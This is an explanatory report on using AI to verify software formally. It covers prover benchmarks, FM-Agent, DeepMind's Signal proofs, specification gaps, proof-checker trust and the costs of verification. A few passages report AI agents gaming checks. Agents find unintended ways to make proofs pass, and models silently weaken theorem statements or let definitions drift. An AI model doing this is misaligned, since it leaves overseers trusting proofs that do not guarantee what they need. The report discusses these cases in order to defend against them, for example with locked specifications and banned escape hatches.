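### VeriSoftBench and Verina

Benchmarks make it easier to compare provers, though their scores go out of date quickly. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including verified compilers, programming languages and cryptographic protocols. Each general-purpose model had eight attempts per theorem, with up to three rounds of repairs per attempt. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 34.8% of the theorems when it had to find the relevant definitions in the whole project and 41.0% when the researchers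 picked them out.

Scores are much higher on an easier subset of 100 theorems, which the researchers prepared for Aristotle, a specialised prover that can't use the standard format. In this version, the prover can see the helper theorems that come earlier in the same file. Gemini 3 Pro's score on these 100 theorems rose from 41% to 65% when it could see the helper theorems. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced a score of 94% on VeriSoftBench for its prover Aleph without mentioning the subset, but the company's product page, *Aleph Prover*, gives the number of tasks as 100.

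Verina contains 189 smaller programming tasks. Li and colleagues gave an agent a formal specification and had it write both the program and its proof. Claude Code and Codex solved all 189 tasks with each of the four models the researchers tested. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* also claims a perfect score and says the benchmark's authors confirmed it. It notes that Verina has no public leaderboard.

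| Tasks | Prover | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSoftBench, all 500, whole project | Gemini 3 Pro | 34.8% | Xin and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, all 500, relevant definitions supplied | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | Xin and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, easier 100 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | Xin and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, easier 100 | Aristotle | 69% | Xin and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Aleph | 94% | Logical Intelligence |
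| Verina, all 189 | Claude Code and Codex | 100% | Li and colleagues |
| Verina, all 189 | Aleph | 100% | Logical Intelligence |

Verina is now too easy to show differences between leading models, and Li and colleagues call its tasks "LeetCode-level", after a website of programming exercises. The 41.0% result on VeriSoftBench probably understates what AI can do now, because Xin and colleagues tested models from late 2025.

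Newer models also do well on some proofs from real software. The NTP4VC benchmark has 600 formulas that verification tools generated from real verified projects. Claude Code and Codex proved between 574 and 589 of them. With Opus 5, Li and colleagues' system proved 589 and showed that the other 11 were false.

### What a kernel would add

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't show that AI can verify a kernel, partly because of a kernel's size. A typical Verina task depends on about 3 definitions specific to its project, compared with about 38 for a VeriSoftBench theorem. When it had to find the relevant definitions itself, Gemini 3 Pro proved 43.7% of the VeriSoftBench theorems from the 21 smaller projects but only 10.9% of those from the two largest. In a kernel, every operation has to preserve every invariant, so even a small change can affect many proofs.

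Concurrency adds another difficulty. The cryptographic functions in Ho and colleagues' project run from start to finish without another thread changing their data. The seL4 theorems largely avoid the problem too, because they cover only a single core.

A proof about a kernel also needs an accurate description of the instructions the kernel uses to change how the machine behaves. For instance, after the kernel loads a new page table, the same address may lead to different data. Ho and colleagues modelled 133 low-level operations, mostly processor instructions, but these operations only calculate values.

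Finally, the benchmarks supply the theorems. SHA-3 has a published standard that gives the exact steps, and a team can translate it almost line by line. A new kernel usually has no such standard, so its developers would have to write the specification and find the invariants themselves. Ho and colleagues' agents wrote many of the intermediate conditions for their proofs, which suggests that AI could help with the invariants. However, the conditions in a kernel span far more of the code.

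### FM-Agent reasons without a proof checker

FM-Agent avoids the need for formal specifications by having a model reason about code in English. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, designed it for large AI-written systems whose developers may not know what each function should do. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a precondition and a postcondition in English for each function, based largely on what the functions that call it expect.
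2. The model goes through the function in small blocks and writes down what should be true after each one.
3. If the final statement doesn't imply the postcondition, the model records a possible bug.
4. The model writes up to ten tests to trigger the bug, and reports it to developers only if one succeeds.

Basing the conditions on the callers helps avoid repeating a function's mistakes. In Anthropic's C compiler, for example, one function accepted a word as a C keyword only if it began with one of 16 characters. The list left out `n`, so the compiler didn't recognise `nullptr`. When Claude Code wrote a specification from that function alone, it copied the faulty rule. The specification based on the callers didn't contain the rule, so the mismatch revealed the bug.

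Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems that AI agents had written. It took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens.

| System | Lines of code | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | 143,000 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, Nvidia's machine-learning library | 108,000 | 141 |
| The VibeOS kernel | 15,000 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a set of database query engines | 11,000 | 19 |

Four of the 23 VibeOS bugs corrupt memory or overflow the stack, and two cause infinite loops. Another makes a network test fail immediately if its time limit is under 10 milliseconds, because the code rounds the number of attempts down to zero.

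The developers of the other three systems had already tested them in several ways, so the results show that this kind of reasoning finds bugs that ordinary testing misses. A simpler version of FM-Agent found 57 bugs in the compiler, compared with 339 for the full version. The simpler version wrote specifications from the functions themselves and skipped the block-by-block reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

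FM-Agent's verdicts are not machine-checked proofs. It can send a condition to an automatic solver if the condition is precise enough, but a model still has to translate the condition from English into a formula and decide most other questions. Ding and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee soundness, so code it approves could still be wrong. FM-Agent also doesn't handle concurrent functions.

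In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. But even rare errors add up over a long argument. If each of 20 steps had a 98.6% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would be right only about 75% of the time. A proof checker rejects a proof if even one step is invalid.

A test that triggers a predicted bug is stronger evidence than the model's reasoning, especially if the result can be compared with another program's. FM-Agent could compare Anthropic's compiler with GCC. VibeOS has no such reference, so unless a bug causes an obvious failure such as a crash, FM-Agent has to check the result against a specification that a model wrote. If that specification is wrong, correct behaviour can look like a bug. When FM-Agent reports nothing for a function, the function may be correct, the model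 may have missed a bug, or all ten tests may have failed to trigger one.

### AI-written kernels and proofs

None of the published accounts of nanokrnl, VibeOS, Google's operating system, Ginux, SpecOS and the Fable 5.2 system reports a machine-checked proof of the kernel's functional correctness. These are only six projects, so another team may have verified an AI-written kernel.

SpecOS may be the easiest of the six to start from, because it already has a written specification. Its developers would still have to formalize that specification before a proof assistant could check anything.

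## What must people still check when AI writes the proofs?

Even after a proof checker accepts a proof, someone has to read the theorem, including every definition and assumption behind it, and decide whether it guarantees what users need. They also have to find out which code and machine it applies to. Google DeepMind's work on the Signal messaging protocol, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how much is left to read.

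### Proofs about Signal's compiled code

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents proved several security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says the work took four weeks and lists its stages:

1. Researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
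2. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's proof checker accepted them against the approved specifications.
3. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The proofs are about machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. This choice accounts for most of the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 5.3 million of the 6.5 million lines of Lean connect the machine instructions to a description of what they should do. The other 1.2 million contain the reasoning about the protocol. (The summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines" without explaining the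 difference.)

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The proved properties include forward secrecy, meaning stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning a conversation can become safe again after a temporary break-in.

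Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box that only the right key opens. The attacker can read, block, replay and recombine messages, but can't exploit a weakness in the encryption itself. A computational proof works with actual strings of bits and with probabilities. It shows how to turn any attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its cryptographic components, and typically ends in a bound like this:

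P(attack on the protocol) ≤ n₁ × P(attack on component 1) + n₂ × P(attack on component 2) + …

Here each n is roughly the number of times the protocol uses that component. If the protocol uses a single component a million times, and the attacker has a 2^−100 chance of breaking it each time, the attacker's overall chance is at most about 2^−80. The bound is only useful if the components are that hard to break, and the proof doesn't show that they are.

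EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs consider only attackers with ordinary computers. The proof that the initial handshake stays secret from a future quantum computer is symbolic, so it assumes that the post-quantum encryption is secure. The news site Libnanews adds that in PQXDH's published specification, mutual authentication still depends on an assumption about ordinary cryptography. So not every guarantee the protocol makes is post-quantum.

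| Part of the system | Position in the proofs |
|---|---|
| Setting up a session and exchanging messages between two people | Proved |
| Compilation to machine code | Covered, because the proofs are about the compiled program |
| Low-level cryptographic components | Assumed to meet their contracts |
| Lean's description of the Arm processor | Trusted |
| Key generation | Left out |
| The Signal app and the phone it runs on | Left out |

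A contract here is a statement of what a component returns and what an attacker can't do with it. The theorems assume that these contracts hold, so they would still be valid if a mistake in a component's code broke its contract. Proofs like Ho and colleagues' for ML-KEM could replace some of these assumptions, but only if they covered the same code that libsignal uses.

Tom's Hardware calls the result a "complete formal proof of the code", which is too strong. The compiled program was a small command-line tool linked with libsignal, and the proofs don't cover all of the library. In particular, they leave out key generation. If that code drew its random numbers from a predictable source, an attacker could guess a user's keys even though all the theorems would still be true.

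The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. To check whether the specifications could be used to distinguish good code from bad, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each faulty version violated a symbolic security theorem. This is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough to find a proof. However, the team already knew about both bugs, and EconoTimes doesn't mention a similar test of the computational theorems.

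### Where the human effort went

Schneier (2026) welcomed the project in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, and a reader of his blog asked who was going to read six million lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading them all would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. But the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which would take about 130 hours to read at the same speed. A few experts could do that within the four weeks. These lines deserve more care than ordinary code, though, because no proof checker can detect errors in them.

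The 1% that the agents flagged is harder to interpret. If "codebase" means all the Lean code, 1% is 65,000 lines, more than twice the trusted part. The flagged code may include definitions inside the proofs that the agents considered risky. People then depend on the agents to choose what they look at. A safer method for definitions is to have a program list every definition that a theorem's statement uses, directly or indirectly, and have people read them all.

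Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", according to Tom's Hardware. With seL4, by contrast, the proofs took far more work than the specifications. The two projects aren't directly comparable, but one would expect this change when proofs become easy to produce and deciding what to prove is still hard. The researchers also say that writing specifications against real code was a "stress test for the literature", presumably because published descriptions of a protocol can leave out details that a program needs.

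AI also helped write the specifications. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports that Chaudhuri told Wired he doesn't want AI to produce both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself. The project therefore had people review every specification. This is a sensible division of work, but reviewing specifications is difficult because a missing statement is harder to notice than a false one. The team also had help that most projects lack, because the Signal Foundation had already done some formal verification of its own.

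### An allocator that gives one frame to two programs

The page allocator used earlier as an example of a kernel proof shows how much a missing statement can matter. Suppose a model leaves out of the allocator's specification both the statement that a frame f stops being free once `alloc` has given it to a program p and the invariant that a frame is free exactly when it has no owner.

That leaves a shorter specification:

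{free = A, owner = O, A is not empty}

f := alloc(p)

{f ∈ A, owner = O with f now assigned to p}

This looks reasonable. The program gets a frame that was free, and the kernel records the new owner. The following code meets it:

```
alloc(p):
    f = stack[n - 1]
    owner[f] = p
    return f
```

The proof is short. A isn't empty, so n is at least 1 and `stack[n-1]` is one of the free frames. The next line assigns that frame to p and changes no other owner. A proof checker would accept this proof for every program and every set of free frames.

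But the code never reduces n. If program 1 requests memory and gets frame 7, that frame stays on the list, so when program 2 requests memory, it gets frame 7 too. Both calls meet the specification because frame 7 was in the free set each time. The two programs can now read and overwrite each other's data.

A test that allocates two frames and compares them would find the fault immediately. In the earlier example, a proof caught a double release that ordinary tests missed, so it makes sense to use both tests and proofs.

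Restoring either missing part would have made the proof fail. With the invariant restored, frame 7 has an owner after the first call but is still in the free set, which violates the invariant. Stating the same requirement in two ways is therefore useful in a specification, even though it looks redundant.

Reviewers can also test a specification by trying to prove something that should follow from it. For example, two calls in a row, with no release in between, should return different frames. Under the full specification, the first call leaves A ∖ {f₁} as the free set and the second returns some f₂ from that set, so f₂ ≠ f₁. This can't be proved from the short specification, because the code above is a counterexample. Reviewers can also plant a known bug, as the Signal team did. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to exclude that bug.

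### Assumptions that contradict each other

A theorem can also be true because its assumptions are never met. Suppose the theorem about `alloc` assumes that at least one frame is free, that every frame has an owner, and that free frames have no owner. No state of the machine satisfies all three. Since the theorem only covers states that do, it is true whatever `alloc` does. Someone could replace the code with a routine that always returns frame 0, and the proof checker would accept that as well.

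A contradiction is easy to see among three assumptions on one line, but harder to see when the assumptions are spread across hundreds of definitions. People can rule one out by producing a state that satisfies every assumption and having the proof checker confirm it.

Axioms are a related danger, because a proof assistant accepts them without proof and anyone writing in Lean can add one. In cryptography, for example, a hash function turns a message of any length into a short value called a hash, often of 256 bits, and security depends on attackers not finding two messages with the same hash. A model could easily misstate this as the axiom "different messages always have different hashes", which is false because there are more possible messages than hashes. From this axiom and the definition of the hash function, Lean could derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction it can derive anything,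 including that a broken protocol is secure. The accurate assumption is that pairs of messages with the same hash exist but are hard to find.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so people don't have to search for them. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves properties of a system that protects AI agents' stored memories from tampering, comes with such a list. It confirms that the main theorems don't use `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean inserts when a proof contains the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing step. The paper discloses that some of its automatic checks rely on Lean's evaluator, which runs programs, in addition to the proof checker. It also lists ten differences between the model and the real system, and corrections the researchers made to their specification while formalising it. Several parts of the design, including the protocol for sharing data between users, have no machine-checked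 proof.

An axiom report doesn't show whether the code that runs is the code that was proved correct. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute tells it to run one piece of code while proofs refer to another, so a programmer could prove a slow version correct and ship a fast one with a bug. The command `native_decide` settles a question by compiling and running a program, so Lean's compiler must be trusted too. Li and colleagues forbid their code-writing agent from using `implemented_by`, `native_decide` or `sorry`. The agent may edit only the text between two markers, and can't change the specification, the theorem or the list of imported files.

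### A wrong description of the hardware

Proofs about a kernel or a compiled program depend on a mathematical description of the processor, which can be wrong or too simple. For example, if the description leaves out the processor's stored copies of address translations, people can prove that a program loses access to a frame as soon as the kernel changes the page table, even though a real processor may still use an old copy. The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel handles these copies correctly, and its similar assumption about cache maintenance turned out to be false.

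Testing is useful here because a model of a processor predicts what each instruction will do. A team can run an instruction on many inputs, both on the real chip and in the model, and compare the results. The tests could still miss a difference in some rare case, but the team has to do this work only once for each type of processor, and every later proof benefits.

### The bugs around a verified zlib

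Some faults lie in code that the theorem doesn't mention. One example is Claude's Lean rewrite of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura's essay describes how Claude wrote this version with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

In April 2026, the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent attack the Lean version, lean-zip, with fuzzers and tools that detect memory errors. He reported no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults in the code around it.

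One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, which nobody had verified. An archive records the size of its contents, and the parser allocated that much memory without checking the figure. A tiny malicious file could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To reserve space for an array, the runtime added the size of a small header to the requested length. If the length was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to a small one. The runtime then reserved a block that was far too small, and the program could write past the block's end.

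The proof was valid despite both. In Lean's logic, an array's length is an ordinary whole number, which can't wrap around. Compiled Lean programs rely on the runtime to carry out those mathematical operations faithfully, and that assumption failed for every program that could reach that code, whether or not it had proofs.

The theorem is also weaker than a quick reading suggests. It covers only data that the library's own compressor produced, so it guarantees nothing about a file from an attacker. It would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged. To rule that out, a specification would have to describe the compressed format.

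The code that people verify may also differ from the code they run. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a description of the company's own methods, explains that its tools can't translate some production Rust. In those cases its engineers write a simpler version of the function and verify that, as they did with `fold_matrix` in the cryptographic library Plonky3. The company describes the two versions as equivalent, but anyone relying on the result has to check whether that equivalence was proved, tested or only argued. For unsafe Rust, the company proves the safe core and uses other tools on the rest, so a report on such a project should specify which result applies to which lines.

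### Trusting the proof checker

All of this assumes that the proof checker is correct. If a bug let it accept a single false statement, a proof of anything could follow from that statement.

Lean reduces the risk by separating building a proof from checking it. The elaborator turns the short commands that people and models write into a proof with every step filled in. It is large and complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because a much smaller proof checker then examines the finished proof. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), a study of proof-writing agents, lets the elaborator build proofs in its Lean tasks but uses only the proof checker's result to decide whether they are valid.

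AI makes faults in the proof checker more worrying. A mathematician who understands the theorem and writes a few thousand lines a year is unlikely to hit an obscure bug without noticing. Agents produce millions of lines, and their goal is to have the proof accepted. Some of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests showed that a system working towards a passing result may find an unintended way to pass.

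The best protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run the same proof through several checkers. Lean (2026) lists four in a June presentation: the reference version in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public site that compares them. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its developers might otherwise never have found. DeepMind has released its Signal proofs, so outsiders can run those through several checkers too.

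Agreement among checkers is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but their developers all implement the same logic and may misread the same difficult passage, much as many of Ron and colleagues' agents made the same mistake. Adding checkers also can't catch a bad theorem. All four would accept the proof about the allocator that gives one frame to two programs.

### Fixing the theorem before the code exists

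If people have to read the theorem anyway, it helps to write it before an agent produces any code and to prevent the agent from changing it. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. Each kernel must match a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library in which the same calculation is usually much shorter and easier to read.

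The work proceeds as follows:

1. Experts fix a Lean description of the graphics processor and of each operation in its language, and measure it against real hardware. They also fix the formal meaning of the PyTorch program.
2. When a GPU kernel arrives, a fixed translator turns it into Lean.
3. LARK tries to prove that no two of its threads access the same data in a conflicting way.
4. An agent divides the program into segments, and Lean checks that together they do the same as the whole.
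5. Agents prove that each segment matches its part of the PyTorch program.

If K is the GPU kernel and S the reference, the theorem is

for every input x and every starting state σ that holds x in the agreed place,
K finishes without a fault when started in σ, and its output is S(x).

Because the theorem covers "every starting state", a proven program cannot depend on data left in memory. The system must also prove that a suitable starting state exists for every input, which rules out the contradictory assumptions described above. The agents write neither the theorem nor the translation, so their mistakes lead to "a failed proof, never a wrong theorem".

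One example program multiplies two large matrices. A group of 32 threads copies a strip of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the strips and moves on to the next. The threads have to wait for each other before they load new strips, or a fast thread may overwrite numbers that a slow one is still reading. Leaving out one line of about 300 causes this fault. Tests can miss it, because on a particular processor the threads may always finish in time. LARK rejects the faulty program and reports two threads that access the same memory cell.

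LARK used Claude Opus 5.5 to verify all five of the harder GPU kernels in a benchmark, and the open model GLM 5.3 to verify 10 of the 12 simpler ones. It also verified nine of ten programs from widely used open-source software and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. When the researchers deliberately broke correct programs, LARK rejected every faulty version.

People must accept some large simplifications in advance. LARK calculates with exact numbers, while graphics processors round. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so 2,048 + 1 − 2,048 gives 0. LARK leaves such errors to testing. Its model also gives the processor unlimited memory, so a program that writes outside its own data can still satisfy the theorem. That may be tolerable for a calculation, but such writes would be among the first errors to rule out in an operating-system kernel.

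Operating system developers could follow the same order of work, agreeing on the processor description and the meaning of each system call before asking agents for code. They would have to write that specification without a PyTorch program to start from, and they would need another way to deal with concurrency. LARK can treat threads as if they ran one after another because the threads in a GPU kernel work on separate data until they all reach the next barrier. Threads in an operating system kernel continually share queues and page tables, and can't all wait for one another at barriers.

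## Can verification grow as fast as generation?

Verification can't currently grow as fast as generation if it requires a proof that a whole kernel meets its specification. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove and review the result, and that work seems to have sped up far less.

### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose that code arrives at a rate of G lines a week and developers verify V lines a week to some stated standard. The amount of unverified code then changes by G − V each week:

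backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (G − V) × t

How fast code can be verified depends on the standard it has to meet. Rust's compiler checks code outside unsafe blocks for memory errors as fast as a model can write it. For a proof of functional correctness, people or agents have to write a specification, produce a proof, run it through a proof checker and repair it whenever the code changes. The slowest of these steps limits the speed of verification.

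Even if the rate of verification (V) grows faster than the rate of generation (G), it can take a long time to catch up. Suppose G starts at 100 times V and doubles every year. If V triples every year, it would take more than 11 years to overtake G, and the backlog of unverified code would grow until then. If V grows tenfold every year, it would take just under three years.

The cryptographic project by Ho and colleagues suggests that human review is now the bottleneck. People spend a few days reviewing each algorithm that an agent has worked on for about a week. If a review takes three working days, one reviewer can't keep up with even two agents. The project's nine components average about 1,850 lines of Rust, so the reviewer could cover about 3,100 lines a week. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Ginux at about 88,000 lines a week. Matching that pace would take about 29 such reviewers, even if a kernel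 were as easy to verify as cryptography.

Checking finished proofs relies more on computers than on people, but it can still be slow. Ho and colleagues mention slow proofs for large functions as a bottleneck. A contributor to a discussion of *rewrite all the code all the time* on the forum LessWrong points out that engineers put far more effort into making AI models fast than into making verification tools fast. If agents produce millions of lines of proof, slow tools could start to matter. For now, specification and review seem to limit verification more.

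### What verification costs per line

Anthropic's C compiler cost about $0.20 a line to generate. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars a line, so the table assumes $3, or 15 times the generation cost. For comparison, the table also includes the seL4 team's 2014 estimate for verifying a second kernel and a rule of thumb for high-level security certification. Heiser credits the rule of thumb to Green Hills, which sells certified operating systems.

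| Work | Cost per line | 38-minute kernel (5,100 lines) | Ginux (139,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating code, at the C compiler's rate | $0.20 | $1,020 | $27,800 |
| Verifying it with AI, assumed rate | $3 | $15,300 | $417,000 |
| Building and proving a second kernel like seL4 | $127 | $648,000 | $17.7 million |
| Certification, without a proof about the code | $1,000 | $5.1 million | $139 million |

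The ratio of 15 depends heavily on the example. Fable 5's output for the 38-minute kernel cost about $20, so verifying that kernel at $3 a line would cost more than 700 times as much as generating it. On the other hand, Ginux's line count includes tests, which nobody would need to verify.

The $3 also appears to leave out people's time. If a reviewer costs $1,000 a day and spends three days on 1,850 lines, review adds about $1.60 a line. As models get cheaper, review would make up a larger share of the total cost.

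Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, a fixed price per line underestimates the cost of verifying large systems. Ginux is about 27 times as large as the 38-minute kernel. If its specification were larger by the same factor, verifying it would take roughly 740 times as much work and cost about $11 million.

Dividing a system into parts helps. If a specification of size n splits into k equal parts that people can verify separately, the effort falls from n² to

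k × (n/k)² = n²/k

The $417,000 in the table is therefore based on the assumption that Ginux splits into about 27 independent pieces, each the size of the 38-minute kernel. Heiser calls the formula highly optimistic because the parts' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. He also says a minimal microkernel has little internal modularity because its functions depend so much on one another.

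### Cryptography and concurrent kernels

Cryptographic code is a favourable case for verification, because it has published standards and other threads don't interfere with it. Ho and colleagues' tools can't handle concurrency or interior mutability, Rust's term for changing data through a shared reference. Kernels rely on both. A lock, for example, lets several threads hold references to the same queue and take turns changing it.

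A project at MIT suggests that AI can help verify this kind of code too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel, that researchers built with Claude Code in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. Concurrent separation logic is a method for reasoning about threads that share memory. The main theorem covers the kernel and the user-level code running on it. The researchers verified the standard version of xv6, which its programmers hadn't designed for proof, apart from fixing some bugs and making a few minor changes, such as disabling unsafe debugging code.

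The proof has about 1.6 million lines for a kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 240 lines of proof per line of code. Ho and colleagues needed about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust, counting definitions and specifications as well as proofs. If cost rose in proportion to these ratios, $3 a line would become about $50, and verifying 5,100 lines would cost about $260,000. This is a rough guess, because the two projects used different proof assistants and the length of a proof is a poor measure of its cost.

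The researchers also set out the overall plan in substantial detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and intermediate layers. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. xv6 is a small and well-understood kernel, whereas the developers of a newly generated one might first have to work out why it is built as it is. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that concurrent kernels are beyond AI provers.

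### Repairing proofs after a change

A team that keeps its code verified has to spend some of its time on old proofs. Suppose it can prove P lines a week and has already verified S lines. Each week, changes break the proofs for a fraction c of those lines, and repairing a line takes a fraction r of the original work. Repairs then use up r × c × S of the team's weekly capacity, and nothing is left for new code once

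S = P / (r × c)

A team that can prove 3,000 lines a week could maintain at most 150,000 lines if 2% of its verified code broke each week and repairs took as much work as the original proofs. If repairs took a tenth of the work, it could maintain up to 1.5 million.

Proofs can fail even if nobody changes the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for moving data safely between buffers, which he wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language that allows specifications in the code. He had proved it correct seven years earlier, but the latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete this one. Ochem expected to need several days to repair the proof by hand, which meant finding the failed checks, trying longer time limits and adding intermediate statements to guide the prover.

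An AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few high-level hints. At Ochem's request, it then revised the proof to work with a prover time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600. The original code helped because it already included the properties to be proved and much of the reasoning. The agent could also see from the prover's output exactly which checks still failed.

Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is one success that he chose to publish. The repair was also an easy kind, since the code and its specification were already right.

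Changes to the code cause more trouble. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rearranged small verified programs in 458 ways, using Lean to confirm that each new version behaved exactly like the old one. They then tried the old proofs unchanged. For instance, moving code into a helper function would break a proof that began by replacing the main function's name with its code. That step would now produce only a call to the helper, so the next step would fail.

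On average, 4.3% of such structural changes left a human-written proof intact, compared with 13% to 27% for proofs by three specialised models. But changing a single name in the proof fixed 51 of the 54 eligible failures among the human proofs and 58 of the 85 among the models'. So broken proofs may be common but easy to fix. The programs were very short, though, and those with human proofs were typically a single line.

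Repairing a proof takes more judgement when a change makes an old invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a case in a verified garbage collector, a component that frees memory a program no longer needs. Its developers extended it to handle data that programs can modify, which invalidated the invariant behind the existing proofs. An agent helped repair the proofs, but the paper describes the work as supervised maintenance rather than autonomous proving.

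Agents can also get a failing proof to pass by changing the theorem. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the most worrying behaviour was a model silently changing statements to make them easier to prove. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how such changes built up in a project that began with nine files of definitions and main theorems and used ChatGPT to look for proofs. A later comparison with the original outline found changes to definitions, assumptions and public claims, although each edit had seemed acceptable at the time. Of 100 named declarations, 84 had kept exactly the same formal content.

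Software can detect this kind of drift by comparing every theorem with an approved copy, but a person still has to decide whether a change is justified. Repairs are therefore likely to stay fast only while the specification stays the same.

### Verifying less code

Developers can also shrink the backlog by reducing how much code needs proof. One way is to run unverified components on a small verified kernel that isolates them from one another.

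Shimizu (2026), a Japanese programmer, used this approach in QEDOS, an AI-assisted system built on seL4. QEDOS accepts encrypted web requests and forwards them to an internal server. It has no command line or remote login for an attacker to use, and it divides its work among five isolated components:

1. The first accepts network connections.
2. The second handles encryption and holds the private key.
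3. The third interprets each web request.
4. The fourth decides whether to allow it.
5. The fifth connects to the internal server.

The component that holds the key can't connect freely to internal servers, and the component that connects to them can't read the key. An attacker who takes over the request interpreter should therefore get neither the key nor unrestricted access to the servers. But isolation only limits the damage a bug can do, so a flaw in the encryption component could still expose the key.

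Shimizu ran 13 checks with Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, and all of them passed. They include checks that the request interpreter never reads past the end of an array and that the system never chooses a server outside the approved list. Shimizu acknowledges that each check covers particular code, a limited range of inputs and stated assumptions, and that nobody has shown that QEDOS is safer than Linux. Shimizu also had AI help choose the safety conditions, write the code and write the checks, so the AI could have missed the same danger in all three.

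QEDOS has run only in QEMU. A related version that runs on Linux and shares some of its code handled 10,000 simultaneous connections in a load test. QEDOS runs on 64-bit x86 processors, and the seL4 Foundation lists no proof of integrity or confidentiality for seL4 on those processors. These are the properties that matter most for keeping components apart.

Heiser's group is also trying to verify the components. Most components in its LionsOS, another system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code. One network driver has 569, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Since seL4 enforces the boundaries between components, people can verify each one separately, which makes the n²/k saving more realistic. Heiser reports that early trials with automatic tools show this is feasible, and expects the full verification to finish in 2027.

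There is some practical evidence for isolation too. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to take over a drone protected by seL4. Nobody succeeded, according to Heiser, but a conference gives attackers only a few days.

Developers could also refuse any code without a proof. Burns and colleagues recommend building models that generate code and proofs together and use failed proofs to improve both. In the backlog model, requiring proofs limits G to V, so the backlog can't grow, but code arrives more slowly.

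*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, along with its specifications. SPARK's prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and the developers also ran 1,600 tests. They still found a fault that the proof had missed because "the relevant property had never been specified", and they credit the software's reliability to several layers of checking rather than to proof alone.

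Using a language with stronger compiler checks, such as Rust, is an easier way to reduce verification work because it leaves fewer properties to prove. Those that remain are often specific to the system.

### Will verification catch up?

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* gives the pessimistic view: "Trusting it takes years." Its best argument is that verification is only one of the obstacles, since someone also has to own the code, answer for its failures and be able to patch it. But the post doesn't explain why trust would take years. A long record of ordinary use takes years to build, but a proof may not, as the speed of Ho and colleagues' agents suggests. The post is also less pessimistic than that line, because it expects the gap to close as checking improves and models learn to write safer code.

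De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the gap will widen unless verification grows with generation. He points to Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL cryptographic library that exposed users' private communications and survived two years of code review. Since review missed this bug in code written by people, it is unlikely to cope with far more code from AI. He wants developers to build a shared stock of verified components so that many projects benefit from each proof. Every project that reuses a verified component would have less new code to verify.

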